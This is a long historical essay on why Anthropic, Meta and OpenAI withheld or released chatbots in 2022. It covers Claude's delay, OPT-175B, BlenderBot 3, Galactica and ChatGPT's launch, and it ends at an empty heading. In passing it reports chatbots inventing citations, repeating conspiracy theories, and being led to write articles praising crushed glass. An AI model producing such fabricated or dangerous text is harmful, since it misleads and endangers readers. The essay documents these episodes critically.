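In Brown's account, the decision was less clear-cut than a chief executive weighing a launch and rejecting it. He says Anthropic did not know whether it wanted to make Claude a product or whether doing so would be good for the world, and had not thought through how it would achieve its aims. It also lacked the serving infrastructure, the computers and software needed to run a model for large numbers of users, and Brown thinks a 2022 launch would have failed for that reason.

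According to Brown, Anthropic lacked the infrastructure partly because it was unsure about launching and put off building it, a delay he considers a mistake. The missing infrastructure therefore doesn't show that the ethical doubts were an excuse, though it gives some reason to question Amodei's remark at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic arguably had the chance to "seize the ChatGPT moment". In the summer of 2022 the company could probably have offered Claude to more testers or opened a waiting list, but by Brown's account it could not have served the public on ChatGPT's scale.

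### Five explanations in three years

Anthropic is not known to have explained the decision publicly in 2022. Clark discussed testing AI systems at length in his testimony but gave no reason for keeping Anthropic's own models private. *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a Future of Life Institute interview with Amodei and his sister, Anthropic's president, covered the company's mission and research strategy. It came out on 4 March, probably too early to deal with a model trained that spring.

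The explanations that followed are these:

| When | Who | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic | It gave safety research priority over public use, and began deploying Claude when the gap to public systems had narrowed |
| 2024 | Amodei, interviewed by Perrigo | He worried about the consequences, wanted more internal safety testing, and did not want to trigger a race to build bigger systems |
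| Early 2025 | Amodei, at the Council on Foreign Relations | Anthropic was unsure of Claude's safety properties and unsure that it wanted to start a race |
| August 2025 | Brown, in the InfoCaptor transcript | Anthropic doubted that a product would be good for the world, and could not have served the public |
| February 2026 | Amodei, quoted by NDTV | He feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely |

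Concern about safety or wider harm appears in all five, but it takes different forms. The 2023 post described Claude as a tool for safety research and did not claim that Claude itself was unsafe. In 2024 and 2025 the concern was Claude's own behaviour, which called for more testing. By 2026 Amodei was talking about how much time developers would have to make AI systems safe if competition sped up. A company could hold all three concerns at once, but they would justify different delays, because Anthropic could finish testing one chatbot in months, while safety research had no obvious end.

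Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers cannot be certain what a model can do until a very large number of people use it. Clark had made a similar point to the Senate in 2022, telling it that outside users had discovered that GPT-3 could write simple computer programs and that outside researchers had exposed biases in facial recognition systems. By that reasoning, internal tests could have reduced the uncertainty about Claude, but only wider use could have settled much of it. A larger trial would have served this purpose better than complete secrecy or an immediate public launch.

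Anthropic first explicitly mentioned the fear of a race in 2024, but its 2023 post had already raised related concerns. That post mentions Claude in a passage about research that makes AI more capable. Anthropic says there that it generally does not publish such work, because it does not want to speed up progress, and that it tries to be careful about demonstrating new abilities. Elsewhere in the post, it warns that competition could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems. A reader in March 2023 could have inferred that Anthropic had held Claude back for fear of a race, although the company did not say so directly.

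The idea of a gap between Claude and public systems also makes most sense as an argument about competition. ChatGPT's launch meant that Claude would be less of a surprise, so releasing it would put less new pressure on other developers, but the launch did not make Claude any safer. If Anthropic had been worried only about Claude's faults, the abilities of other companies' chatbots would have been a poor guide to when Claude was ready. The post says the gap had narrowed, not that it had closed, so Claude may still have been ahead when Anthropic began to deploy it.

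Anthropic's publications are harder to reconcile with avoiding a race. The April 2022 paper explained how to turn a language model into a helpful assistant, and the company also released much of the data on crowdworkers' preferences. In the 2023 post, Anthropic classed RLHF as safety research but acknowledged that it also has economic value and that people disputed the label. Rivals could use the work to build better chatbots. OpenAI had already described its own version of the method, so the leading laboratories probably learned little from the paper. But Anthropic, like DeepMind with Chinchilla, restricted access to its model much more tightly than access to its methods.

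Amodei has also come to describe the decision with more confidence. In 2024 he told Perrigo that he suspected it had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". At the Council on Foreign Relations he said Anthropic had not been sure it wanted to be the company that started a race. In the NDTV report, Anthropic saw how powerful its model was, feared an arms race and chose to wait, with no sign of hesitation. Brown remembers the company hesitating, which fits the earlier versions better.

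Amodei and Brown stood to benefit from these accounts by the time they gave them. According to Perrigo, many people in AI safety saw the withholding of Claude as evidence that Anthropic put safety ahead of money. When the interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations asked Amodei for examples that would answer a cynic who thought the company's mission was marketing, the delayed release was one of those he gave. Their interest doesn't make the story false. Anthropic had already stated in March 2023 that it had trained Claude the previous spring and chosen not to deploy it, and Brown's version, which includes an admission of poor planning, is not especially flattering. The exact motive is the least well supported part of the story, because no document from 2022 that records it has been made public.

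### The money behind the decision

Anthropic could afford to wait, at least for a time. In April 2022 it announced that it had raised $580 million. Perrigo reports that $500 million came from FTX, the cryptocurrency company run by Sam Bankman-Fried, which bought shares without voting rights. Earlier investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Several early funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and took an early interest in catastrophic risks from AI.

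Anthropic had about 50 employees and a large new investment, so it did not need Claude to earn money immediately. It is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public mission against investors' returns. These conditions made a delay easier than it would have been for a startup running out of cash. Launching was still tempting, because Anthropic was the smallest and least well-funded of the companies building frontier models, and a popular product would have attracted customers and investors.

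FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The collapse came too late to explain why Anthropic had held Claude back that summer. It may have given the company a reason to look for income and new investors that winter, since its largest backer could no longer provide money. Neither Amodei nor Brown mentions this as a reason for releasing Claude in 2023, and without the company's accounts for that period it is only a possibility.

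When FTX collapsed, its shares in Anthropic became part of the bankruptcy estate, which sold most of them in March 2024 to repay the people FTX had defrauded.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

A dispute that began in 2024 concerns whether the withholding of Claude followed a promise. In March of that year Anthropic released Claude 3, and its announcement described the largest version as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Critics replied that the company had told people it would not do this. Much of the argument took place in an online discussion, *Anthropic AI made the right call*, where participants described the supposed promise in different ways. The differences matter for judging both releases:

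- **Anthropic would never advance the state of the art.** A company that kept this promise could not even have built the first Claude for research, if the model was as far ahead as Amodei remembers.
- **Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.** This would have allowed it to build Claude in 2022 but not to release it while it was well ahead of public systems. Whether Claude 3 broke such a promise depends on how large an advance it was.
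- **Anthropic would release only its second-best models, or wait for a competitor to release something as good.** This fits the events of 2022 and early 2023 closely, and would have ruled out releasing the best model on the market.

Critics attributed the wording about launches to Moskovitz, who reportedly came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". As an early investor, he had reason to pay attention to such a statement. But his original post was later taken down, and the discussion includes no letter, contract or recording from the time. He may have described his impression accurately but mistaken a statement of intent for a commitment.

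The writer Gwern Branwen recalled talking with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out. As Branwen understood it, Anthropic's policy was to build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, give the public access only to second-best ones, and let somebody else move first. This is the most useful account for understanding the first Claude because the conversation took place while Anthropic was withholding the model. If it is accurate, Amodei was talking about race avoidance before anyone knew how successful ChatGPT would be. However, Branwen published the recollection only in 2024, after the company's 2023 explanation had become well known, and presented it as an impression.

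An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2023 disputed that there had been any commitment. In *Anthropic AI made the right call*, the employee described talking regularly with senior staff before joining without ever hearing of one. Staff had said they wanted to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research, but the employee had always understood these as general thoughts about strategy. The employee thought the most likely explanation was "an honest miscommunication" that had grown as people repeated it.

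One critic answered that another member of Anthropic's staff had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022. The critic sent the employee the exact words in private, and the employee replied that the critic had misdescribed them. Outsiders cannot judge who is right, because neither the speaker's name nor the quotation is public. A participant who joined the discussion late thought it implausible that a commercial company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars in investment would keep such a promise for long. That is a good reason to have doubted the promise, but it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's leaders made one.

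Another participant pointed out that Anthropic could have misled people without lying. Its staff might have known that many people in AI safety believed the company had made a commitment, and left the belief uncorrected because it helped the company. This would explain both the critics' impressions and the employee's denial. The explanation depends on the company's leaders having known how common the belief was, and the discussion offers no evidence that they did.

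Anthropic's publications contain no promise about the frontier. In the 2023 post the company says it does not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, which is close to the critics' version, but it describes its release decisions as a balancing act. The post also announces commitments under which the company would develop models above certain levels of capability only if it could meet safety standards. In *Building Anthropic*, Amodei traces that policy to talks in late 2022 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. They first considered a single limit on scaling until researchers had solved certain safety problems, then replaced it with a series of thresholds that each called for stricter precautions. Such a policy restricts a dangerous model even if competitors have a better one, but allows a safe model to be the most capable in the field.

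By August 2023, Amodei was openly defending the decision to stay at the frontier. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if this became too expensive, Anthropic could work with less advanced models, but he doubted it would learn enough from them. The alternative was to find the money and accept the trade-offs, which he thought were positive on balance. A company can be at the frontier without advancing it, so his position is compatible with some versions of the alleged promise. But the strategy was hard to carry out, because Anthropic needed models about as good as the best, and investors to pay for them, while trying not to encourage anyone else to go faster.

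Based on these accounts, Amodei probably gave at least two people the impression that Anthropic had a policy against leading with public releases, but the accounts do not establish that he presented it as binding. The decision to withhold Claude in 2022 does not resolve the question, because Anthropic could have made it either under a firm rule or by judging each release individually. In *Building Anthropic*, one of the founders cites "make less promises and keep more of them" as a lesson they had been good about early on.

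## Meta's OPT-175B, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

While DeepMind, Google and Anthropic kept their models from the public, Meta released three large ones in 2022: the text model OPT-175B in May, the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August, and Galactica, a model for scientists, in November. Meta's researchers found much the same faults in their models as DeepMind and Google had in theirs, but saw them as a reason to give outsiders access. Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online through several days of bad press, but took down the Galactica demo after three days, less than two weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

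| Model | Who could download the weights | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, up to 66 billion parameters | Anyone | None |
| OPT-175B | Researchers whom Meta approved | None |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 and 30 billion | Anyone | The 3-billion version, for adults in the United States |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion | Researchers whom Meta approved | For adults in the United States |
| Galactica, up to 120 billion | Anyone | 15 to 17 November 2022 |

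### OPT-175B

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to reproduce GPT-3. The largest model, OPT-175B, had the same 175 billion parameters as GPT-3, and its training was planned for the same 300 billion tokens, so the two models took about the same compute. OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples.

GPT-3 was two years old by then, and the best withheld models were far ahead of it. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by another team at Meta, reports that OPT-175B scored 23.0% on multiple-choice astronomy questions, slightly worse than guessing, while DeepMind's Gopher scored 65.8% and Chinchilla 73.0%. Meta was more open than DeepMind, but its model was much weaker.

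Meta licensed every size of OPT for noncommercial use only. It gave the weights of OPT-175B to approved applicants, whereas OpenAI had never given out the weights of GPT-3. According to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), the model could run on 16 of Nvidia's V100 chips. A university laboratory might have had that many, but hardly anyone had them at home.

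Meta also published the team's logbook, a day-by-day record of the training. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and the researchers estimated that it also restarted automatically more than 70 times. When the model's error shot up, the team went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with smaller adjustments to the weights. Lockwood calculated from the logbook that the training job was running only 52% to 59% of the time. Developers usually left such details out of their papers, although anyone training a very large model for the first time would run into similar trouble.

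Meta argued mainly that outsiders needed access to the model to study its harms. Without it, Meta wrote, researchers could do little to design ways of detecting and reducing harm, and the work would fall to the few organisations rich enough to train such models. Zhang and colleagues added that the whole research community should define terms such as "risk" and "bias". They also wanted to save others the energy of training a copy. They estimated OPT-175B's carbon emissions at 75 tons, compared with 500 for GPT-3 and 380 for Gopher, though the OPT-175B figure doubled when they counted trial runs and downtime.

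Meta's argument is a direct challenge to DeepMind's decision to reserve Gopher for its own researchers.

### Who got in

By 26 July 2022, twelve weeks after the announcement, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for OPT-175B. Meta (2022) had admitted 668 "entities" in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial research laboratories:

668 / 4,500 ≈ 0.148

That is at most 15%. Meta was admitting people gradually, so it had not necessarily rejected the rest. The two numbers may also count different things, since several people at one university could each have sent a request.

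Meta's staff checked each request by hand and gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from an institutional email address and described their research in detail. This favoured established researchers, and an independent critic without publications would probably have waited longer.

Meta listed eleven kinds of research that applicants had proposed, including protein design, quantum physics, data compression and translation for languages with little written text. Two, moderating online platforms and analyzing bias in survey interviews, had some connection with social harm. None was explicitly about OPT-175B's own toxicity or safety. These were only examples, so other applicants may well have planned such work, but they suggest that many researchers wanted to use the model as a tool in their own fields.

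### A more toxic model than the one Google withheld

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B for toxicity by giving it the openings of 10,000 texts and having it continue each one 25 times. An automatic classifier then scored the continuations. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. Another test used pairs of sentences to measure how often a model gave a higher probability to the more stereotyped one. OPT-175B did so in 69.5% of cases, compared with 67.2% for GPT-3. An unbiased model would score 50%.

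The researchers suspected the training data, which included a large amount of unmoderated discussion from Reddit. The same data may explain why OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements. The comparison is imperfect because Meta tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which may have added safety controls.

Zhang and colleagues reported that OPT-175B had a "high propensity" to produce toxic language and reinforce stereotypes, even after fairly harmless prompts. They had left out known remedies because they wanted a faithful copy of GPT-3. They considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment", and said they intended the licence to direct effort towards measuring the technology's limits first.

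Google had withheld PaLM, yet Meta gave the more toxic OPT-175B to hundreds of institutions. The test results alone therefore cannot explain the companies' different decisions. The companies also differed in whom they wanted to find and fix their models' faults, and in how much they had to lose if the public saw those faults.

### BlenderBot 3

Researchers who had signed a licence could study OPT-175B with little publicity. Meta took a bigger risk on 5 August 2022, when it opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built on OPT-175B, to any adult in the United States.

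Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) built BlenderBot 3 by training OPT-175B further on a large collection of conversations, including some in which crowdworkers had corrected a chatbot's mistakes. For each message, the system determined whether it needed to search the internet or look up its notes on the user. If it searched, it wrote a query, copied a relevant passage from the results and based its reply on that passage. It used a separate classifier and a list of suspect words to check both the user's message and the draft reply, and changed the subject if either looked unsafe.

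The researchers wanted a public demo because paid testers are expensive and may not talk about what interests ordinary users. They also complained that Google had not released the models or data for Meena and LaMDA, which made it hard for others to build on Google's work or compare their own with it.

A small trial on the website had gone fairly well. Users flagged 0.16% of the largest version's 9,197 messages, or about 15, as rude or inappropriate. The users behaved worse. Crowdworkers reviewed a sample of the conversations and judged 31% of the human messages to be bad. They judged 42% of those bad messages, or about one in eight of all the human messages in the sample, to be rude or inappropriate.

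Within days of the launch, people were sharing screenshots of the chatbot's worst replies:

- It claimed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 presidential election and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022).
- In a screenshot that Fortune (2022) described, it called Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich".
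- It said that it was a Christian, and a plumber. Its opinion of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, varied from "great and a very smart man" to "too creepy and manipulative", as Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, reported.

Meta left BlenderBot 3 running, whereas Microsoft had taken its chatbot Tay offline within 48 hours in 2016. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, wrote on 8 August 2022 that the replies were painful to see but that public demos were necessary for building robust chatbots. By then, Meta had collected 70,000 conversations (Meta, 2022). A quarter of participants had given feedback, and users had flagged 0.11% of the chatbot's 260,000 messages, or about 290, as inappropriate.

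The true rate was probably higher, since flagging was voluntary and someone who deliberately provoked an insult had little reason to report it. But even a rate this low produced enough offensive replies for journalists to write about. In CNN's *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of language models, advised people not to take such systems seriously. Meyer thought Meta's defence was fair but worried that a chatbot learning only from Americans would develop an American bias.

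Some of Google's staff had feared this kind of episode. BlenderBot 3 shows that a large company could tolerate one, at least for a small research demo whose users had to acknowledge that it might produce untrue or offensive statements. The case is weaker evidence of what would have happened if Google had put LaMDA into its search engine, where billions of people expected reliable answers.

### Galactica's training and test results

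Meta announced Galactica on 15 November 2022. Its largest version had 120 billion parameters. Taylor and colleagues trained it on a selected collection of 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. The rest included reference works, computer code, chemical formulas and protein sequences. The collection was small, so they went through it more than four times, for a total of 450 billion tokens:

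6 × (120 × 10⁹) × (450 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

That is about the same compute as GPT-3's. In several scientific tests, Galactica did better than larger models or models that other companies had withheld:

| Test | Galactica | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out 434 well-known equations | 68.2% | 49.0% (a 2022 version of GPT-3) |
| Mathematics questions from MMLU | 41.3% | 35.7% (Chinchilla) |
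| MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems | 20.4% | 8.8% (PaLM) |
| Naming the paper cited at a given point in a text | 36.6% | 8.2% (best search tool tested) |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 26% | 21% (OPT-175B) |

The comparison with PaLM flatters Galactica somewhat, because Google had also trained a version of PaLM specially for mathematics, which scored 33.6%.

In the last two tests, Galactica beat its competitors but was still wrong most of the time. For the citation test, the researchers gave it the text of a real paper up to a reference, and it had to produce the cited paper's title. It failed almost two times in three. Because Galactica wrote titles word by word, it could make one up, whereas a search tool that fails this test still returns a real paper. The researchers had tried replacing titles with code numbers, but titles gave more correct citations, although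 smaller models were more likely to invent titles.

"Galactica: A Large Language Model for Science" presented the model as "a new interface for science" that might one day write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on its own. Meta's researchers had also used Galactica to help write the paper. Near its end, the paper acknowledged that language models needed some way of verifying their statements before anyone used them in a product. It left verification for future work, and Meta put the demo online without it.

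### Three days online

Scientists began testing Galactica in their own fields. Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found its answers "wrong or biased" but authoritative in tone, and called it dangerous. According to Vice, Galactica attributed nonexistent papers to real researchers. It also returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of an automatic filter.

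In *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) asked Galactica to explain technical ideas from their own research. It used the right vocabulary but confused the details of related algorithms. They also reproduced screenshots of articles Galactica had written on the benefits of antisemitism and of eating crushed glass.

The critics had two main objections. Snoswell and Burgess argued that a tool for explaining science is useless if only an expert can tell when it is wrong, though they conceded that an expert could still use it to draft text. Black and others feared that people would mass-produce fake papers, which overworked reviewers would struggle to catch.

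Meta took the demo down on 17 November. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" Asking for an article in praise of crushed glass could reasonably be called misuse, but Black, Snoswell and Burgess had asked about their own subjects, as Meta had intended scientists to do.

Meta said it had "paused" the Galactica demo and that researchers could still use the models, whose weights remained available. Pausing the demo answered the objection that casual readers could mistake Galactica's output for science. It did little to prevent fake papers, because anyone with the skill and hardware to produce them in bulk could download the model and run it without Meta's filter.

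A year later, Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, gave his own account, quoted in Willison (2023). He said that eight people had built Galactica, about a tenth as many as on similar teams. They were overstretched and "lost situational awareness", and they released a demo of a base model "without checks". A base model has had no further training in how to respond to users. The demo carried four warnings about hallucinations, and the team had trusted people to treat it accordingly.

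Taylor also said the team had wanted to learn what scientists would ask, partly to use their questions for RLHF. The team had no customers like those of OpenAI's API, so it showed the public an untuned model to gather material for tuning it. Taylor complained that journalists had asked about things outside the model's field, but added that "we should have known better".

### Why ChatGPT stayed up

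ChatGPT also invented facts, and users noticed quickly. OpenAI left it online, and the public took to it. BlenderBot 3 is useful for working out why, because it came from the same company as Galactica and also survived:

| | BlenderBot 3 | Galactica | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | Meta | OpenAI |
| Presented as | A chatbot for research and entertainment | A source of scientific knowledge | A research release of a general chatbot |
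| Training in how to respond | Sample conversations and corrections | Some sample tasks within the main training | Sample conversations and RLHF |
| Warned users about errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Stayed online | Demo withdrawn after three days | Stayed online |

Warnings do not explain the difference, since all three models had them. Meta's poor reputation is not enough to explain it either, because Meta had the same reputation in August, when it kept the BlenderBot 3 demo running while the chatbot was repeating conspiracy theories. LeCun felt that people had attacked Galactica unfairly, and some of the criticism was aimed at Meta as well as the model. Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, which reproduces part of an MIT Technology Review article, includes a complaint about the company's "hubris". Snoswell and Burgess, writing the day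 before ChatGPT came out, called OpenAI more conscientious than Meta, though still imperfect.

RLHF probably made a real difference to the most shocking outputs. A base model asked for an article on the benefits of eating glass tends to write one, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse many such requests. RLHF is a less complete explanation for differences in false statements, because it had reduced InstructGPT's inventions without ending them. Nobody has published a test of Galactica and the first ChatGPT on the same scientific questions, so it is unclear which was more accurate. Pineau told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The TruthfulQA result weakly supports this claim, but it compared Galactica with other untuned models.

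The audience also mattered. Galactica's first users were largely scientists, who could spot errors in their own fields and consider invented references a serious offence. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a poem or a draft email could find the result useful even if the chatbot was unreliable about facts.

The way Meta presented Galactica seems the best single explanation for this. The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected that Meta had offered the model as a place to get facts when it worked like autocomplete, according to a press report reposted by World Culture Pictorial. Pineau largely agreed in 2023. She said the gap between people's expectations and the state of the research had been too big, and that Meta should have published a guide to responsible use. She also called it a "low-key release", which is hard to reconcile with Meta's talk of a new interface for science, or with the report on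 Slashdot that Meta had encouraged everyone to try the demo.

The three releases differed in several ways, so no comparison can fully separate these causes. Meta chose to end the Galactica demo, and it might have kept the demo online despite the criticism, as it had with BlenderBot 3 in August. A project by eight people was easy for a large company to give up.

The episode made Meta more cautious about access. When it announced its next language model, LLaMA, in February 2023, it required researchers to fill in a form to get the weights. Asked why, LeCun blamed the reaction to Galactica, saying that people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time Meta had made a model available to everyone.

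## OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT

In mid-November 2022, at about the time Meta took down the Galactica demo, OpenAI's staff learned that they had two weeks to release a chatbot. They launched ChatGPT on 30 November. It was based on a model that developers had been able to use for months, and most people at the company expected little interest. The launch ended the period of withholding, although OpenAI withheld GPT-4, a much stronger model that had finished training in August, from the public until early 2023.

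### The plan before November

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalled in 2025 that OpenAI had talked about building a chatbot before it opened its API, but did not think its models were good enough. The company later noticed developers chatting with the models in the Playground, a web page for testing them. By 2022 some employees were working on a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface, according to a 2026 Reuters article that Inside Retail republished.

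Once OpenAI had GPT-4, it planned to launch a chatbot that used it. Altman remembered a target of January 2023, while four people told Reuters that officials had at one point considered March. In a February 2023 article that Willison quotes, Forbes reported instead that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot in the autumn to work on tools for particular fields. They changed their minds in November, after those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and Stable Diffusion and similar programs had set off a boom. Both accounts imply that in early autumn OpenAI did not intend to release a chatbot based on an older model that year.

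### Why OpenAI hurried

Kevin Roose gave an early account of the decision to launch ChatGPT in a New York Times column on 3 February 2023, which Picciano (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* In mid-November 2022, an executive told staff that they would release "Chat with GPT-3.5" free to the public in two weeks. This confused some employees, who had spent the year working towards GPT-4. Roose's sources said that some executives feared rivals would upstage OpenAI with their own chatbots before GPT-4 was out. The executives also thought that quickly releasing a chatbot based on an old model would bring in feedback for improving the new one. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot and launched it 13 days after the announcement.

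Roose did not name the executives' rivals, but the Reuters article on Inside Retail names Anthropic. Its sources said that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November, and that Altman told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) also attributes the rush to a rumour about Anthropic, but adds that Anthropic was not planning an imminent release.

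Altman told Stratechery, without mentioning competitors, that he and some colleagues had worried about releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface at the same time. They thought people who had seen neither would feel as if a machine had passed the Turing test, in which a computer must pass for a human in conversation. They wanted to introduce the chat interface first, with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Most of the staff disagreed because they did not think GPT-3.5 would impress anyone, but Altman decided to release it. He wanted the chatbot out before the holidays because GPT-4 was due in January.

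These accounts are largely compatible. Altman's account explains why OpenAI separated the chatbot from GPT-4, and the rumour explains why the order came so suddenly. The approaching holidays were another reason for a tight deadline, but OpenAI had known about them all year. The order surprised staff, which fits a reaction to outside news better than a gradual plan to prepare the public.

Fear of a rival was therefore probably one of the causes of the launch. Roose reported it within three months, long before Anthropic became OpenAI's main competitor. The evidence that the rival was Anthropic is weaker, because the Reuters account depends on unnamed people who spoke while the two companies were competing to sell shares to the public. Altman had an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that OpenAI was easing the public into a new technology.

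If the rumour prompted the launch, it brought OpenAI's chatbot forward by one to four months, depending on whether the earlier target was January or March. In that case, keeping Claude from the public did not prevent the kind of race Amodei later said he had feared.

### What was new and what was not

ChatGPT's success puzzled its builders because they had changed so little. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published in MIT Technology Review. Leike said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman said ChatGPT did not differ much from them in raw ability, as measured by standard tests, but was easier to use.

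| | GPT-3.5 on the API | ChatGPT at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Tuning | Following instructions | Following instructions and holding a conversation |
| Form | A prompt, or a connection to the developer's own software | A conversation on a web page |
| Intended users | Developers | The general public |
| Price | Paid by usage | Free |

ChatGPT's tuning was newer than its underlying model. OpenAI used the InstructGPT method and added conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant, using suggestions from a model. Liam Fedus, one of the scientists who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the conversational data had made a big difference.

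The people who ranked the chatbot's replies also rewarded habits that suited an assistant, such as asking about unclear requests and admitting to being an AI system. The phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" became common because they liked it, not because anyone had written it into the chatbot.

Developers got a comparable model only two days before the launch, when OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, on 28 November. According to the data company Scale, quoted in VentureBeat, this model used full RLHF, while its predecessor had learned only from written demonstrations and highly rated outputs. The claim that ChatGPT's technology had been available for most of a year is therefore true of the underlying model, but less so of the finished assistant.

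Free access and the chat format were a bigger change for the public. People who had never programmed could ask for something, see what was wrong with the answer and ask again. OpenAI had also become less cautious about open-ended applications than it had been in 2020.

### How OpenAI judged the risk

The model and the methods were familiar, so the team prepared for the launch much as it had for earlier ones. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the team did not consider ChatGPT a completely new risk. GPT-3.5 could already produce all of ChatGPT's unwanted outputs. Employees and outside groups tried to make ChatGPT misbehave, and trusted users had early access. In what Schulman called "limited evaluations", it seemed somewhat more factual and safer than other models.

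OpenAI thus compared ChatGPT with what people could already use, whereas DeepMind and Google had compared their chatbots with what a finished product would need and judged that they fell short. OpenAI's standard is much easier to meet, and it favours a company that has already released something, since each release makes the next easier to justify. It also takes little account of the number of users. A fault that a few thousand developers had learned to work around could affect millions of people who had never heard of it.

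On ChatGPT's first day, a user got it to write about the health benefits of crushed glass, the subject that had helped discredit Galactica two weeks earlier. Gary Marcus wrote, "Who needs Galactica when have ChatGPT?", according to VentureBeat.

Accounts differ on how many employees tested the model. Leike told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI" had sat down and tried to break it. But Willison (2023) quotes an article in The Atlantic saying that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened. Leike was probably exaggerating, or staff may have tested the model without knowing when it would be released.

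Some of those involved doubted that ChatGPT was good enough to launch. In a podcast that OpenAI (2025) published, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, recalled that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had asked the model ten difficult questions the night before the launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Chen said OpenAI had a real decision to make that night about whether to go ahead.

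Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in the same podcast that the team could always have asked for two more weeks to train a better model. He was glad that it had not, because users' feedback was valuable. The first version didn't save past conversations, although the team expected people to want this, and it was the first thing users requested.

### Expected and actual users

ChatGPT's developers had used better models for months, so they found it hard to imagine how it would look to a newcomer. They had also seen Meta's BlenderBot 3 attract little lasting interest and Galactica fail. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (Nolan, *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'*).

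On the eve of the launch, Brockman expected "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times article quoted by New Savanna (2023). The Atlantic reported that some OpenAI employees bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. According to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), someone suggested a million, and others called that wildly optimistic. This may have been a remark in conversation and not one of the bets.

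Some people were pessimistic about ChatGPT, but Altman says he expected it to do well, though not as well as it did. Fedus said a private trial had given the team some confidence.

| Period | Reported users | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| First five days | 1 million | Brockman on Twitter, according to The Atlantic as quoted by Willison |
| December 2022 | 2 million | A tweet by Brockman, described by Roose in the column Picciano reprinted |
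| By early February 2023 | More than 30 million | Two unnamed people with knowledge of the figures, in the same column |
| Early 2023 | 100 million | An outside estimate based on data from SimilarWeb, according to Willison |

After five days, ChatGPT had ten times as many users as the most optimistic bettor had expected after a week. Two people who saw the exchange told Roose that Altman had Brockman delete the tweet about two million users because he thought it was unwise to advertise such rapid growth.

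The figure of 100 million users became famous, but it is among the least certain. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison trusted the figure of 30 million more, because SimilarWeb estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. Roose's sources also reported about five million visits a day, or roughly 150 million a month. That would be five visits a month for each of 30 million users, but only one and a half for each of 100 million. Either is possible, since many people may have tried ChatGPT once and left. The two figures may also count different things, such as registered accounts and visitors. Even the lower figure meant unusually fast growth, as Instagram had needed nearly a year to reach ten million users.

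OpenAI had not prepared for demand on this scale. Turley recalled on the OpenAI podcast that the company ran out of graphics processors and database connections, and that "nothing was really set up to run a product". Engineers took computing power from other projects. The site often went down, and visitors then saw a page with a humorous poem about the failure.

Altman told Stratechery that the weaker model had helped, because GPT-4 would have attracted even more people. Some at OpenAI still thought the excitement would pass. Andrew Mayne, the podcast's host and a former employee, remembered Altman saying at the Christmas party that it would die down.

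### What the board knew

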